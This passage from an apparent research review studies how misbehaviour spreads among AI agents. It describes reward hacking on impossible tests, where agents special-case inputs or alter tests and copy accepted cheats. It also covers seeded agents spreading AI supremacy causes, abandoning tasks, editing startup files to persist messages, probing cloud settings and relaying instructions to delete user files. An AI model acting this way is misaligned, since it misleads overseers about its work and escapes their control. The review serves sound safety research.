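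The word "misaligned" in the paper's title describes a group that supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether or not that is harmful. A group that leans towards pizza but gets trapped on pasta is misaligned by this definition. If a model leaned towards a harmful opinion, a group trapped against that leaning would count as misaligned too. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the leaning from prompts that listed other agents' opinions, so it may differ from what a model answers alone. Flint and colleagues state that their own use of the term does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values.

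The results therefore only indirectly support the general claim that safe individuals can form an unsafe group. They establish that the majority an agent sees can outweigh its default choice, and that this can keep a group from changing its choice. They do not show whether the same would happen with a harmful action that a model normally refuses.

Agents also converge when they read each other's reasoning, not just their opinions. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss contested topics such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds. Each agent had a role, such as a nurse or an accountant, and an assigned starting view. Agents read the reasoning of some or all of the others, along with their own earlier text. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and paired every group with a control in which the same agents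 saw only their own earlier text.

In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended up with less variety of opinion than the control. Variety, measured as the variance of the agents' positions, fell by an average of 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on who could read whom. It also fell by 44% in the controls, almost entirely in the second round, when the prompt stopped telling agents how strongly to word their views. The prompt change may explain much of that early drop.

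In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a view ended up on the same side, although the two sides had started out about equal. On average, views became more extreme in the groups and more moderate in the controls. Simple averaging would have produced a compromise, whereas a majority pull with β above 1 drives an evenly split group to one side. Because every group began about evenly split, the experiment does not test whether exchanging reasons would move a group already stuck on the side opposite its leaning.

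## How cheating spreads through shared work

Agents that build on each other's work can copy each other's actions as well as their beliefs. Most research on copied behavior is about reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without doing the task the check is supposed to measure. In the shop example, A reward hacks by returning whatever date the test expects, and B and C may copy this from the shared log.

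### Tests that honest code cannot pass

It usually takes a careful reading to tell whether code that passes its tests is correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using programming tasks that each contain a wrong test. For example, a task might ask for a function that reports whether a number is prime, while one of the tests expects the answer for 7 to be "not prime". Code that follows the description fails that test, so an agent can pass every test only by violating the description, such as by treating 7 as a special case, or by changing the test itself. The share of tasks that an agent "solves" is therefore its cheating rate, and the best score is zero.

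This rate depends heavily on the instructions. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt, but 1% of the time under a prompt telling it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test.

Vaid used tasks from this set for the 17 experiments on teams of coding agents, which involved 20,111 agents in total. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests, treat test inputs as special cases or alter the grading software. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents could run the visible tests before submitting, so an honest agent would normally know if its code failed one. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then checked them without knowing which condition each came from.

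### The effect of one accepted cheat

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in only 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's code, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheats in these teams came from live agents, so some of the gap could be due to differences between the problems. When a problem makes cheating tempting, agents are more likely both to see a cheat and to be willing to cheat.

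Vaid removed this difficulty by planting cheats in the record and varying their number. The first cheat had the largest effect. For gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, the cheating rate rose from 17% with no accepted cheat in the record to 58% with one and 68% with three. With three cheats, the rate reached 94% for gpt-4.1 and 100% for gpt-5.6-luna.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the cheat rather than pasting in a teammate's code. Agents copied a cheat more often when another agent had written it (48 of 84) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). They also cheated more often when a cheat appeared as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than when the same cheat appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

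Seeing an accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of every OpenAI model in the study and of two small open-weight models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Permission or a working method

Vaid discusses two explanations for the copying. The record may act as permission, because an accepted cheat suggests that the team tolerates cheating despite the rule. Or it may supply a method, because it contains code that passes when every honest attempt has failed. To test these explanations, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the record's description of it. The results below are all for gpt-5.6-luna. The "acceptance sentence" is the line stating that a submission counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests.

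| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance sentence only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat with no label and no acceptance sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Cheat labelled accepted, no acceptance sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat with no label, plus acceptance sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Cheat labelled accepted, plus acceptance sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

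The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the large ones support both explanations. The acceptance sentence raised cheating by 38 percentage points even when there was no cheat to copy, so learning a method can't explain that increase. An unlabelled cheat raised cheating by 58 points even though the record contained no approval of it.

Even an unlabelled cheat may suggest that cheating is permitted, because it shows that a teammate was willing to break the rule. In a purer test of the method explanation, agents working alone saw a piece of cheating code with no author and no verdict, and cheating rose only from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. Attributing the code to a teammate whose submission had been accepted made no further difference, which is some evidence against the permission explanation. The weak influence of the experimenters' own cheats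 suggests that the form of the code may have limited both effects.

Disapproval reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat with the reviewer's verdict, 59 (34%) cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. "Partial protection" seems a fairer description, since almost every agent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but 34% is still far above the rate for agents working alone. A rejected cheat can still be useful to an agent because the agent can run the tests and find that it works.

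A third possibility is that agents treat an accepted cheat as evidence about what the task requires. If the description and a test disagree and the team has accepted code that fits the test, agents may infer that the description is wrong. This would explain why copying roughly halved in gpt-4.1 (86% to 44%) and gpt-5.6-terra (61% to 32%) when the record included a note that the test was faulty, though gpt-5.6-luna's rate fell only from 95% to 81%. The record still showed the method and its acceptance, but agents no longer had the same reason to trust the test. The note may also have reminded agents of the rule, so the experiment isn't conclusive.

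Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but a model's account of its own choice is weak evidence, as the conformity experiments showed. Vaid also measured activity inside Llama-3.1-8B associated with being told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and agents that saw an unlabelled one scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap considerably, so this comparison adds little to the results in the table.

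### News of what happened to others

Researchers can better separate the effect of permission from the effect of learning a method by studying a violation that takes no skill. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, and these suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Any model could break the rule by recommending a cheaper supplier.

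Some purchase requests ended with news about another office that had bought from an uncertified supplier. News that the office had been fined raised compliant recommendations by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92% when the regulation carried a small fine. News that the office had escaped an audit and saved money lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically reliable in only two of the twelve models, at 41 and 28 percentage points.

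The other office did the same thing in both messages, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards. This supports the view that consequences for others can work as permission or as a deterrent. However, the message about the fine also said that the legal department wanted staff to keep it in mind, and that reminder may explain part of the rise.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how a teammate's words affect other agents when there is no code to copy. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents and a scripted fourth, on tasks with a faulty test. Every agent had a different task, so none could reuse another's solution. The researchers put the agents under pressure by telling them in the prompt that three earlier attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. After all three agents had run their tests,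 the scripted teammate either posted that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", posted that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent.

The message about cheating had a small effect on average. Agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after reading it, compared with 62.9% when the teammate was silent and 55.7% after the honest message. These averages hide differences among the seven models, because a message can do little to change a model that always or never cheats. Ozer and colleagues found that the teammate influenced only the models whose behavior was not already settled.

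Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the teammate's message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate sent none. Agents repeated the teammate's excuse even though the message hardly changed how often they cheated. An excuse is easier to pick up than a habit of cheating because a model can reuse a phrase from its context to explain something it would have done anyway.

Vaid's experiments had a similar result. When the cheater also endorsed its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the endorsement. A teammate's approval seems to matter much less than working code or a statement about what the grading system accepts. Together, the experiments suggest that acceptance by the grading system and a working example can each lead an agent to cheat, and that neither is necessary.

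### Cheating again on a new problem

An agent that sees an accepted cheat may be more likely to cheat on later work, even when the example is out of sight. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

However, both problems were part of one conversation, so the agent's context still contained the accepted cheat and its own earlier code. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the carry-over nearly disappeared, with rates of 39% and 32%. The trained network does not change between problems, so the first result probably depended on text that the fresh agent never received.

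A cheat is therefore likely to persist in the transcript. A system that keeps one long conversation across many tasks would preserve the example, while one that starts each task with a short summary would often lose it. The experiment used ordinary working notes, and notes that described or recommended the cheat might well have a stronger effect. An agent that cheats on a second problem may only be reusing a method that worked, so the cheating does not show that it has adopted passing tests as a goal.

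### Networks of 256 agents

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent worked on a programming problem and could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 were live. The record did not label any submission as accepted.

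On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly arranged links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

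The planted cheater can't have caused all the early cheating. Only six agents, about 3% of the live agents, could see its code in the first round, yet 11% cheated. Many of the other cheaters may have reacted to honest code that failed the faulty test, since such failures alone led some agents to cheat in a separate experiment.

The comparison between 44% and 2% is also less controlled than those with planted records, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours, apart from planting one cheater. If some problems tempt agents more than others, agents on those problems will cheat more and have more cheating neighbours. The problem clearly mattered, because all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second one. The networks show that cheating can spread without official approval, but they don't give a general rate of spread.

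### Cheats that start in training

In Vaid's study, standard models cheated without being specially trained to. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, examined what happens when one member of a team has already learned to cheat. They trained small open-weight models on invented documents that described ways to fool a grader and called those methods misaligned. They then trained the models on hard programming problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, with a grader that could be fooled. The models learned to interfere with the test run so that wrong answers passed.

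Two of these models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 3 12B, served as sources. Fourteen other models, the targets, each read three, five or ten of a source's submissions for other problems and then solved a new one. A heading labeled each submission as having passed the automated grader. Hu and colleagues counted a target's code as a cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these cases by hand and found no mistakes.

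The share of submissions that were cheats ranged from 0% to 84.9%. These are the rates for some of the targets after reading code from the Qwen source, in per cent:

| Target | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
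| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The examples probably caused the cheating. In a control where the sources had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, the sources rarely cheated, and no target cheated in more than 2.1% of its submissions.

The form of the cheat also affected how often it was copied here. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the Gemma source in only 15% to 19% of cases. Hu and colleagues note that the Qwen source put its cheat in a separate file that looked like an ordinary part of the test setup, while the Gemma source usually wrote a bare command with no obvious link to the problem.

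Cheats also spread through a shared memory that listed both agents' past submissions and the grader's verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 28.7% of its submissions when it shared a memory with the Qwen source. GPT-5.5 did not cheat in the same setup.

In another test, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the target turned it into code. All thirteen targets in this test cheated at least occasionally when the Qwen source wrote the plan, but none cheated on more than 1% of problems with an honest planner. Llama 3.3 70B, which had copied nothing from the Qwen source's code, now cheated on 16% to 41% of problems, depending on how much feedback the agents received. The targets were probably following instructions more than copying, since a coder's job is to carry out the plan it receives.

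A cheating agent can also gain influence by looking successful. When a coordinating agent had to assign tasks to one of four coders and could see which had passed the grader before, several models chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of it, though they did not themselves cheat. As that coder receives more tasks, other agents will read more of its code.

### When copying grows and when it dies out

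Suppose agents work in a chain, and each reads the passing submissions of the agent before it. In a theorem by Hu and colleagues, whether cheating increases along the chain depends on how readily agents copy and on how much honest work passes, since honest work makes cheats a smaller share of what the next agent reads.

Let x be the share of cheats among the passing submissions that one agent hands to the next. The next agent reads k of these submissions, chosen at random, before each attempt. If x is small, the chance that it sees exactly one cheat is about kx, and the chance that it sees more is negligible. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent cheats successfully after seeing one cheat. The chance that an attempt produces a new cheat is then about kxθ₁.

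Honest submissions matter because agents only hand on code that passes. Let u₀ be the probability that an attempt passes when the agent has seen no cheats. When cheats are rare, nearly all passing submissions are of this kind. Dividing the new cheats by the passing submissions gives the next agent's share:

next share ≈ (kθ₁ ÷ u₀) × x

The term in brackets is the propagation factor, R. When cheats are rare, their share grows from one agent to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

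Suppose each agent reads five shared submissions and cheats 12% of the time when one of them is a cheat. At the start, 1% of the shared submissions are cheats. In 1,000 attempts, about 50 agents will see a cheat, and about 6 of those agents will cheat too.

- On hard problems, where agents pass honestly 30% of the time, there are also about 300 honest passes. The cheats make up 6 of 306 passing submissions, or about 2%. R is 5 × 0.12 ÷ 0.3 = 2, so the share roughly doubles with each handover while it remains small.
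- On easy problems, where agents pass honestly 90% of the time, there are about 900 honest passes. The cheats make up 6 of 906, or about 0.7%. R is 5 × 0.12 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67, so the share shrinks by about a third with each handover.

The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases. So when honest solutions are scarce, cheating can spread even if only one in eight agents copies the cheat it sees.

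The theorem assumes that agents never cheat without an example and that their responses stay the same along the chain. It also applies only while cheats are rare. Once cheats are common, their share may grow even with R below 1, because several cheats together may be much more persuasive than one.

Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on chains of six agents that all ran the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, they estimated R at 3.40 (uncertainty range 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheating code included comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when it didn't. In the actual chains, the justifications became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next, and cheating rose sharply between the second and third agents. On the full set of problems, R was below 1 and cheating declined.

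The last agent in such a chain spread cheating more effectively than the Gemma model that had started the chain. Qwen3-235B cheated 87.1% of the time after ten examples from the last agent, compared with 15.6% after ten from the Gemma model. Agents along the chain had added an argument to the code, and this increased the cheating. That fits the permission explanation better than the method explanation, since the trick was much the same. But later agents also embedded the trick in otherwise normal code, which may have made it easier to accept.

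In a second test, the researchers mixed correct solutions into the pool of submissions. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted when the added solutions made up 36% of the pool, and declined at 53% and 69%. They estimated the tipping point at about 53%. They ran only three chains at each level, but the result is good evidence that dilution reduces cheating because they changed the supply of honest work directly.

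Vaid's experiments fall outside the theorem. No honest code can pass a faulty test, so u₀ is zero and every accepted submission is a cheat. Honest work still appears in the record, but in the labelled versions it appears only as rejections. This makes faulty tests close to a worst case for contagion, so rates as high as 94% should not be expected where honest work usually passes.

### Why the two studies rank models differently

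Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's study, while every OpenAI model did. In Hu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest copying rate and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all. No model was a target in both studies, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Claude Opus 5 copied the Qwen source much less than Opus 4.7 did, so later Claude models may be less prone to copying. But the tests also differed in at least three ways that could change how the models rank.

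One difference is that Vaid's instructions banned cheating and told agents what to do if the task was impossible. Hu and colleagues' instructions did not ban cheating, and they presented the examples as a library of the team's successful solutions. An agent that copied from the library broke no stated rule, although it did not solve the problem either. This difference alone could explain the differing results, because the wording of instructions greatly changed GPT-5's behavior in ImpossibleBench.

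Agents also had less need to cheat in Hu and colleagues' study, where an honest solution could pass, than in Vaid's, where honest code always failed. GPT-5.5 may have ignored the cheats because it could usually solve the problems. On problems where its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the errors, it cheated 14.5% of the time after three examples from the Qwen source and 24.9% after ten.

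The two studies also involved different kinds of cheating. Hu and colleagues counted only tricks that interfere with the grader, whereas a typical cheat in Vaid's study treated a test input as a special case. Zhong and colleagues found that on one set of tasks, OpenAI's older models mostly wrote special cases, while Claude models mostly changed the tests. If newer models have kept these habits, each study showed its agents a kind of cheat that one developer's models are more inclined to use than the other's.

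A model may also copy less because it did not understand the trick or could not reproduce it. That is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time, but it may explain the low rates of some small models in Hu and colleagues' study. Neither study is a reliable guide to which developer's agents resist copying until someone tests the same models in both set-ups.

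## When an agent takes over another agent's goal

An agent adopts another agent's goal when it starts to pursue an objective that came from that agent and that nobody assigned to it. This goes further than copying a cheat, which an agent may do while still working on its own job. In the online shop, B would have adopted A's goal of faster pages if it had cut loading times instead of fixing the wrong dates, which was its own job. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists goal adoption among the causes of a security breach by OpenAI's own models, but most of the evidence for goal adoption comes from experiments.

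An agent can also lose its goal without adopting another agent's. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it goal drift when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent that checks answers may reject good ones because its own role is to let through only answers beyond doubt.

### Four tests for an adopted goal

There are other possible reasons for B's switch to loading times. B may have copied a method from A that looked useful for fixing dates. It may have obeyed a message from A that read like an order. Or it may be playing along, which means writing as if it shared A's goal because the conversation invites it to, much as a model talks like a pirate when a user starts a pirate story. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

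1. **Does the agent drop its assigned task?** An agent that has only copied a method still uses it for its own job. If B has adopted A's goal, the dates stay wrong.
2. **Does the aim survive a cleared context?** Researchers can start a new session without A's messages. If B still works on loading times, it is no longer just responding to A. The trained network has not changed in the meantime, so the aim must have survived in a file that B reads again.
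3. **Does the agent act on the aim in new situations?** An instruction to shorten the code covers only the code. An agent with the goal of faster pages would also choose smaller images when somebody asks it to redesign the shop's banner.
4. **Does the agent pass the aim on?** B might urge C to work on loading times too, although nobody told it to recruit anyone.

An agent can pass each of these four tests without having taken over another agent's goal. It may drop its own task because a long message distracted it. It may pursue the goal in a later session because a file it reads at the start works as an instruction. It may keep pursuing the goal when the subject changes because it is playing a role, just as a model playing a pirate will stay a pirate. It may also forward a text only because the text asks it to. The tests are more convincing in combination, especially if the agent does worse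 at its assigned task because it is pursuing the new goal. None of the experiments described here ran all four tests on the same agents.

### One agent with a cause in a coding team

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiments on goal adoption. It uses "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that leads agents to spread it once they have adopted it. In the first setting, six agents worked on a software project for 30 turns each. They took tasks from a queue, shared a workspace, sent each other private messages and kept private memory files.

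One of the six was the seeded agent. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, told it to spread a cause. It could only send messages. The causes were the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the first two benign and the others misaligned. They had selected the seeds for how well they spread, so the results show what a successful seed can do but don't measure how often such ideas arise by themselves.

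Just before the end, each of the other agents received a warning that its context was about to be wiped and a last chance to write down what mattered to it. Another model then scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the cause, counted as adoption.

DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI supremacy as a cause, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. The benign causes spread in all the models except DeepSeek V3.2, which did not write about AI welfare in its memory, apparently because it handled the memory tool poorly. The harmful causes therefore met more resistance, but how much depended heavily on the model.

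In one team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the seeded agent began by asking the others personal-sounding questions about whales and then proposed a project. The agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no way to send email. An agent that had started without the cause also sent technical details about whale calls to others. This team meets the first and fourth tests fairly well. The third is less clear because the seeded agent had assigned some of the whale work, and an agent that carries out a teammate's request may only be cooperating.

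A team of Gemini 3 Flash agents gives better evidence of new behavior. After the seeded agent messaged them about AI supremacy, the agents stopped their coding tasks. They wrote manifestos into the workspace and added lines to a startup file so that the message would reappear whenever someone opened a terminal. In one of 20 trials, an agent also probed the settings of the cloud computer it was running on. Actions that could do real harm were rare, while files designed to keep or spread the message were much more common.

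### What survives a cleared context

The coding sessions ended when the agents wrote their final notes, so they could not show whether the cause would outlast the conversation. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues set up a chain of brief encounters. Two agents exchanged messages for ten turns each, and the software then wiped their contexts. An agent that had taken up the cause kept only its files when it next met a fresh agent. One of these files was a self-description, which the agent could rewrite and which the software inserted into the system prompt at the start of every session.

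The coding team's seeds spread poorly here. Two of them, German supremacy and AI supremacy, did not spread even to the first new agent, whose self-description contained ordinary advice about being helpful and careful with users' data. Three others lasted through ten encounters, but the agents at the end of the chain hardly supported the original causes.

The researchers measured support with questions that gave the agent an opening to bring up the cause. To test support for AI welfare, for example, a user might ask for tips on shutting down outdated agents and moving to a newer model. One agent replied that it was the wrong one to advise on this, because it had just read files in which earlier agents promised to treat each other as having worth. The reply is a good example of the third test, since nobody had told the agent what to do about a shutdown. But the agent gave the files as its reason,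 which also shows how close an adopted goal is to a followed instruction.

The researchers then selected new seeds in the chain itself, and these could keep a cause mostly intact over many encounters, often because agents copied the text word for word. When agents paraphrased the message, it tended to become milder. A message about American dominance became one about relying on a common type of processor and operating system. Another about AI welfare lost its claims about rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that take each other seriously. Claude Haiku 4.5 never took up a harmful cause in the chain.

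The milder versions spread just as well as the originals. The agents passed the fourth test but failed the third, because they kept recruiting others for something that no longer contained the original goal. Counting how many agents forward a message would therefore greatly overstate how many have adopted its goal.

### Instructions to carry out an action

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested four seeds that asked for a specific action instead of support for a cause. The actions ranged from creating a text file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four seeds spread in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, even though Haiku had rejected the cause of AI supremacy. An agent can therefore refuse a harmful cause and still carry out a harmful action if it accepts the action as useful. Such an agent has followed a bad instruction but may not have adopted a new goal.

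The results for other models support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4, which had not taken up AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action seeds as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the seeds even when the researchers put them into its self-description. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. The researchers had selected most of these seeds using Haiku, but seeds they selected using Sonnet also failed on Sonnet, even when the action was harmless.

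Where an agent saved the text made a large difference to how often it passed the text on. Of the agents that took up an action seed, 88% wrote it into their self-description, and they passed it on in 55% of later encounters. The other 12% saved it in an ordinary file and passed it on in only 17%. Their failures were mostly because they did not mention it or make a real attempt to share it. After a reset, the text seems to have guided an agent's behavior mainly when it was part of the agent's instructions.

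The second test is weaker in this setting because the system prompt told agents to take on the character in the self-description. An agent that started up and followed the text was doing what its developer had asked. A new agent's earlier decision about whether to put a stranger's text into its self-description file is more revealing.

Outside the laboratory, there is little evidence that goals spread from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, up to March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that looked like attempts to start something self-spreading. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in step wrote most of the messages. A few other agents joined in, but they stopped soon after the seven did. A mock religion lasted a little longer,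 perhaps because the agents' human owners had become interested in it.

### Why idle agents were more open

In the chain, agents without a clear job or character were the most likely to take up and spread an action seed. An empty self-description raised the rate, and a queue of coding tasks lowered it. The transcripts suggest that the tasks helped mainly by distracting agents that had already taken up the seed. These agents would open their project files, carry on with the next task and never mention the seed to their new partners.

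Giving an agent a job therefore did more to keep it from passing on the goal than from adopting it. Giving an agent only a personality did not reliably protect it either. One agent with a pirate personality accepted the whole text and confirmed each step in pirate language.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the effect. At the start of a session, an idle agent received an automatic message telling it to continue its task "or find one to start" and that another agent was available. If that other agent then proposed a project, joining it was a sensible way to follow the prompt. An idle agent also has no task to give up, so its agreement can't pass the first test. The coding team is better evidence because those agents had tasks, and some abandoned theirs.

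### Consciousness, persistence and other recurring themes

The messages that spread shared an odd style. Whatever cause they promoted, they dwelt on consciousness, surviving a memory wipe, resonance and echoes, and agents as "nodes" in a network. Agents that took up a cause often wrote their own memory files in the same style.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether these themes make a message contagious by comparing the successful seeds with fresh ones that had not gone through selection. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the successful seeds and 96% of the fresh ones, so most of the pattern came from Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the seeds, rather than from selection. When the request no longer included wording that might suggest these themes, such as the mention of wiped contexts, the share in fresh seeds fell to 53%. Nearly all the other models they tried produced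 similar themes, so models in general seem to associate this style with ideas that spread.

The themes may still help somewhat. Versions without them spread less well on average when the cause was harmful, but removing the themes made no consistent difference to how the action seeds spread. The researchers also strengthened a pattern of internal activity linked to the themes in two models, and both then contacted other agents more often. This pattern may partly reflect the instruction to spread, because the texts used to find it might have differed in how strongly they called for spreading.

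### Whether a memory entry shows a goal or a role

The main measure in the coding team was what agents wrote in their memory files, which assumes that private notes reflect an agent's actual goals. They may not. The system prompt told agents to record "ideas from teammates", so a page about whales might only record what a teammate had said. Agents were also asked at the end to write down what was important to them, which may have prompted a personal statement.

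One of the example files, from GPT-5.4, reads like the minutes of a discussion. It records the strongest argument that only biological beings matter morally, a reason that argument fails, and a "suggested" right for machines. An agent could write such a note without planning to promote that right. The strict scoring should exclude the most neutral notes, but the scoring model judges only the text, not whether the agent acted on it.

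The dramatic files raise the opposite problem. A memory that proclaims the sovereignty of the network is not neutral, but it sounds like science fiction, and the model may be continuing a story that the seeded agent began. The models' internal activity fits this reading. In two models, the activity linked to the recurring themes was most similar to that for characters such as an oracle, and least similar to that for a student. In one of them, "assistant" was also among the least similar. The models may therefore have adopted the goal as part of playing a different character.

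An agent that is only playing a role can still cause real changes. The Gemini agents stopped their work and altered a startup file, whether or not they had adopted the goal. The difference helps predict what an agent will do next. An agent playing a role will probably return to its task once the cues are gone or a user asks it to stop, while one that has adopted the goal will probably look for ways to continue.

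A memory can also steer an agent that did not write it. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents with different characters talk freely on three simulated social platforms and write their own memories. They then gave some agents another agent's memory but left their character descriptions unchanged. On personality tests, the recipients' scores moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the character descriptions instead had a slightly smaller effect. When the researchers swapped two agents' memories and recent conversations and restarted the simulation, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

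This is good evidence that what an agent writes in its memory affects its later conduct, so the entries in the coding team could have done harm even if they were only notes. It doesn't show whether the entries were goals, because a transplanted memory changed the agent's whole manner, as a new role would, and Alisch and colleagues used the same strongly authoritarian character in all twenty swaps.

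A better test would give a fresh agent the whale memory and an unrelated task that it would do worse on if it spent time on whales. In one version, a header would label the notes as a record of what others said. In another, the agent would have no memory and would be told to play a whale enthusiast. If the agent with the labeled notes keeps returning to whales, and continues after the agent playing the enthusiast has stopped, it would be reasonable to say it has adopted a goal.

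### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

In the experiments so far, one agent tried to persuade the others. An agent may also leave its goal merely because it continues the work of one that has already done so. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while emails from stakeholders pressed it to care about emissions. In this simulation no investment served both aims. The researchers use "goal drift" for any departure from the goal in the system prompt, whatever causes it, and measure it as:

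drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the assigned kind of stock − money in the other kind) ÷ total money

If the fund holds 80% profitable and 20% low-emission stocks, the drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. When all the money is invested, the score equals the share in the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted under this pressure, while the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let each continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure alone, mostly moved further from the profit goal. Versions that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

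The comparison resembles an exposure test, and it shows that an agent that resists pressure may still drift after a handover. But the new agent took over a portfolio as well as a record, so it would keep the inherited drift if it changed nothing. This probably explains some of the results, but not those of Qwen and Gemini, which added to the drift.

In a harder version, the system prompt told agents to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified profit as the new goal and put each new budget into profitable stocks, but did not sell the old low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required agents to use the whole budget.

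Under the third test, these agents had not adopted the other goal, because they followed the assigned one whenever they made a new decision. They had failed to undo their predecessor's decisions. Unclear instructions can contribute to such failures. In the simpler profit task, GPT-5-mini kept the wrong stocks under a looser prompt but consistently reached zero once the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings.

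Another experiment suggests that the drift doesn't require a second agent. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck with profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. A long run of similar choices can outweigh the current instruction even when the model made those choices itself. Some models in the handover experiments may also have been continuing a pattern rather than adopting another agent's aim.

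How closely a model followed its system prompt did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. The researchers tested this by adding a user message that contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it inherited drift easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, yet it had switched goals without trouble when its system prompt changed.

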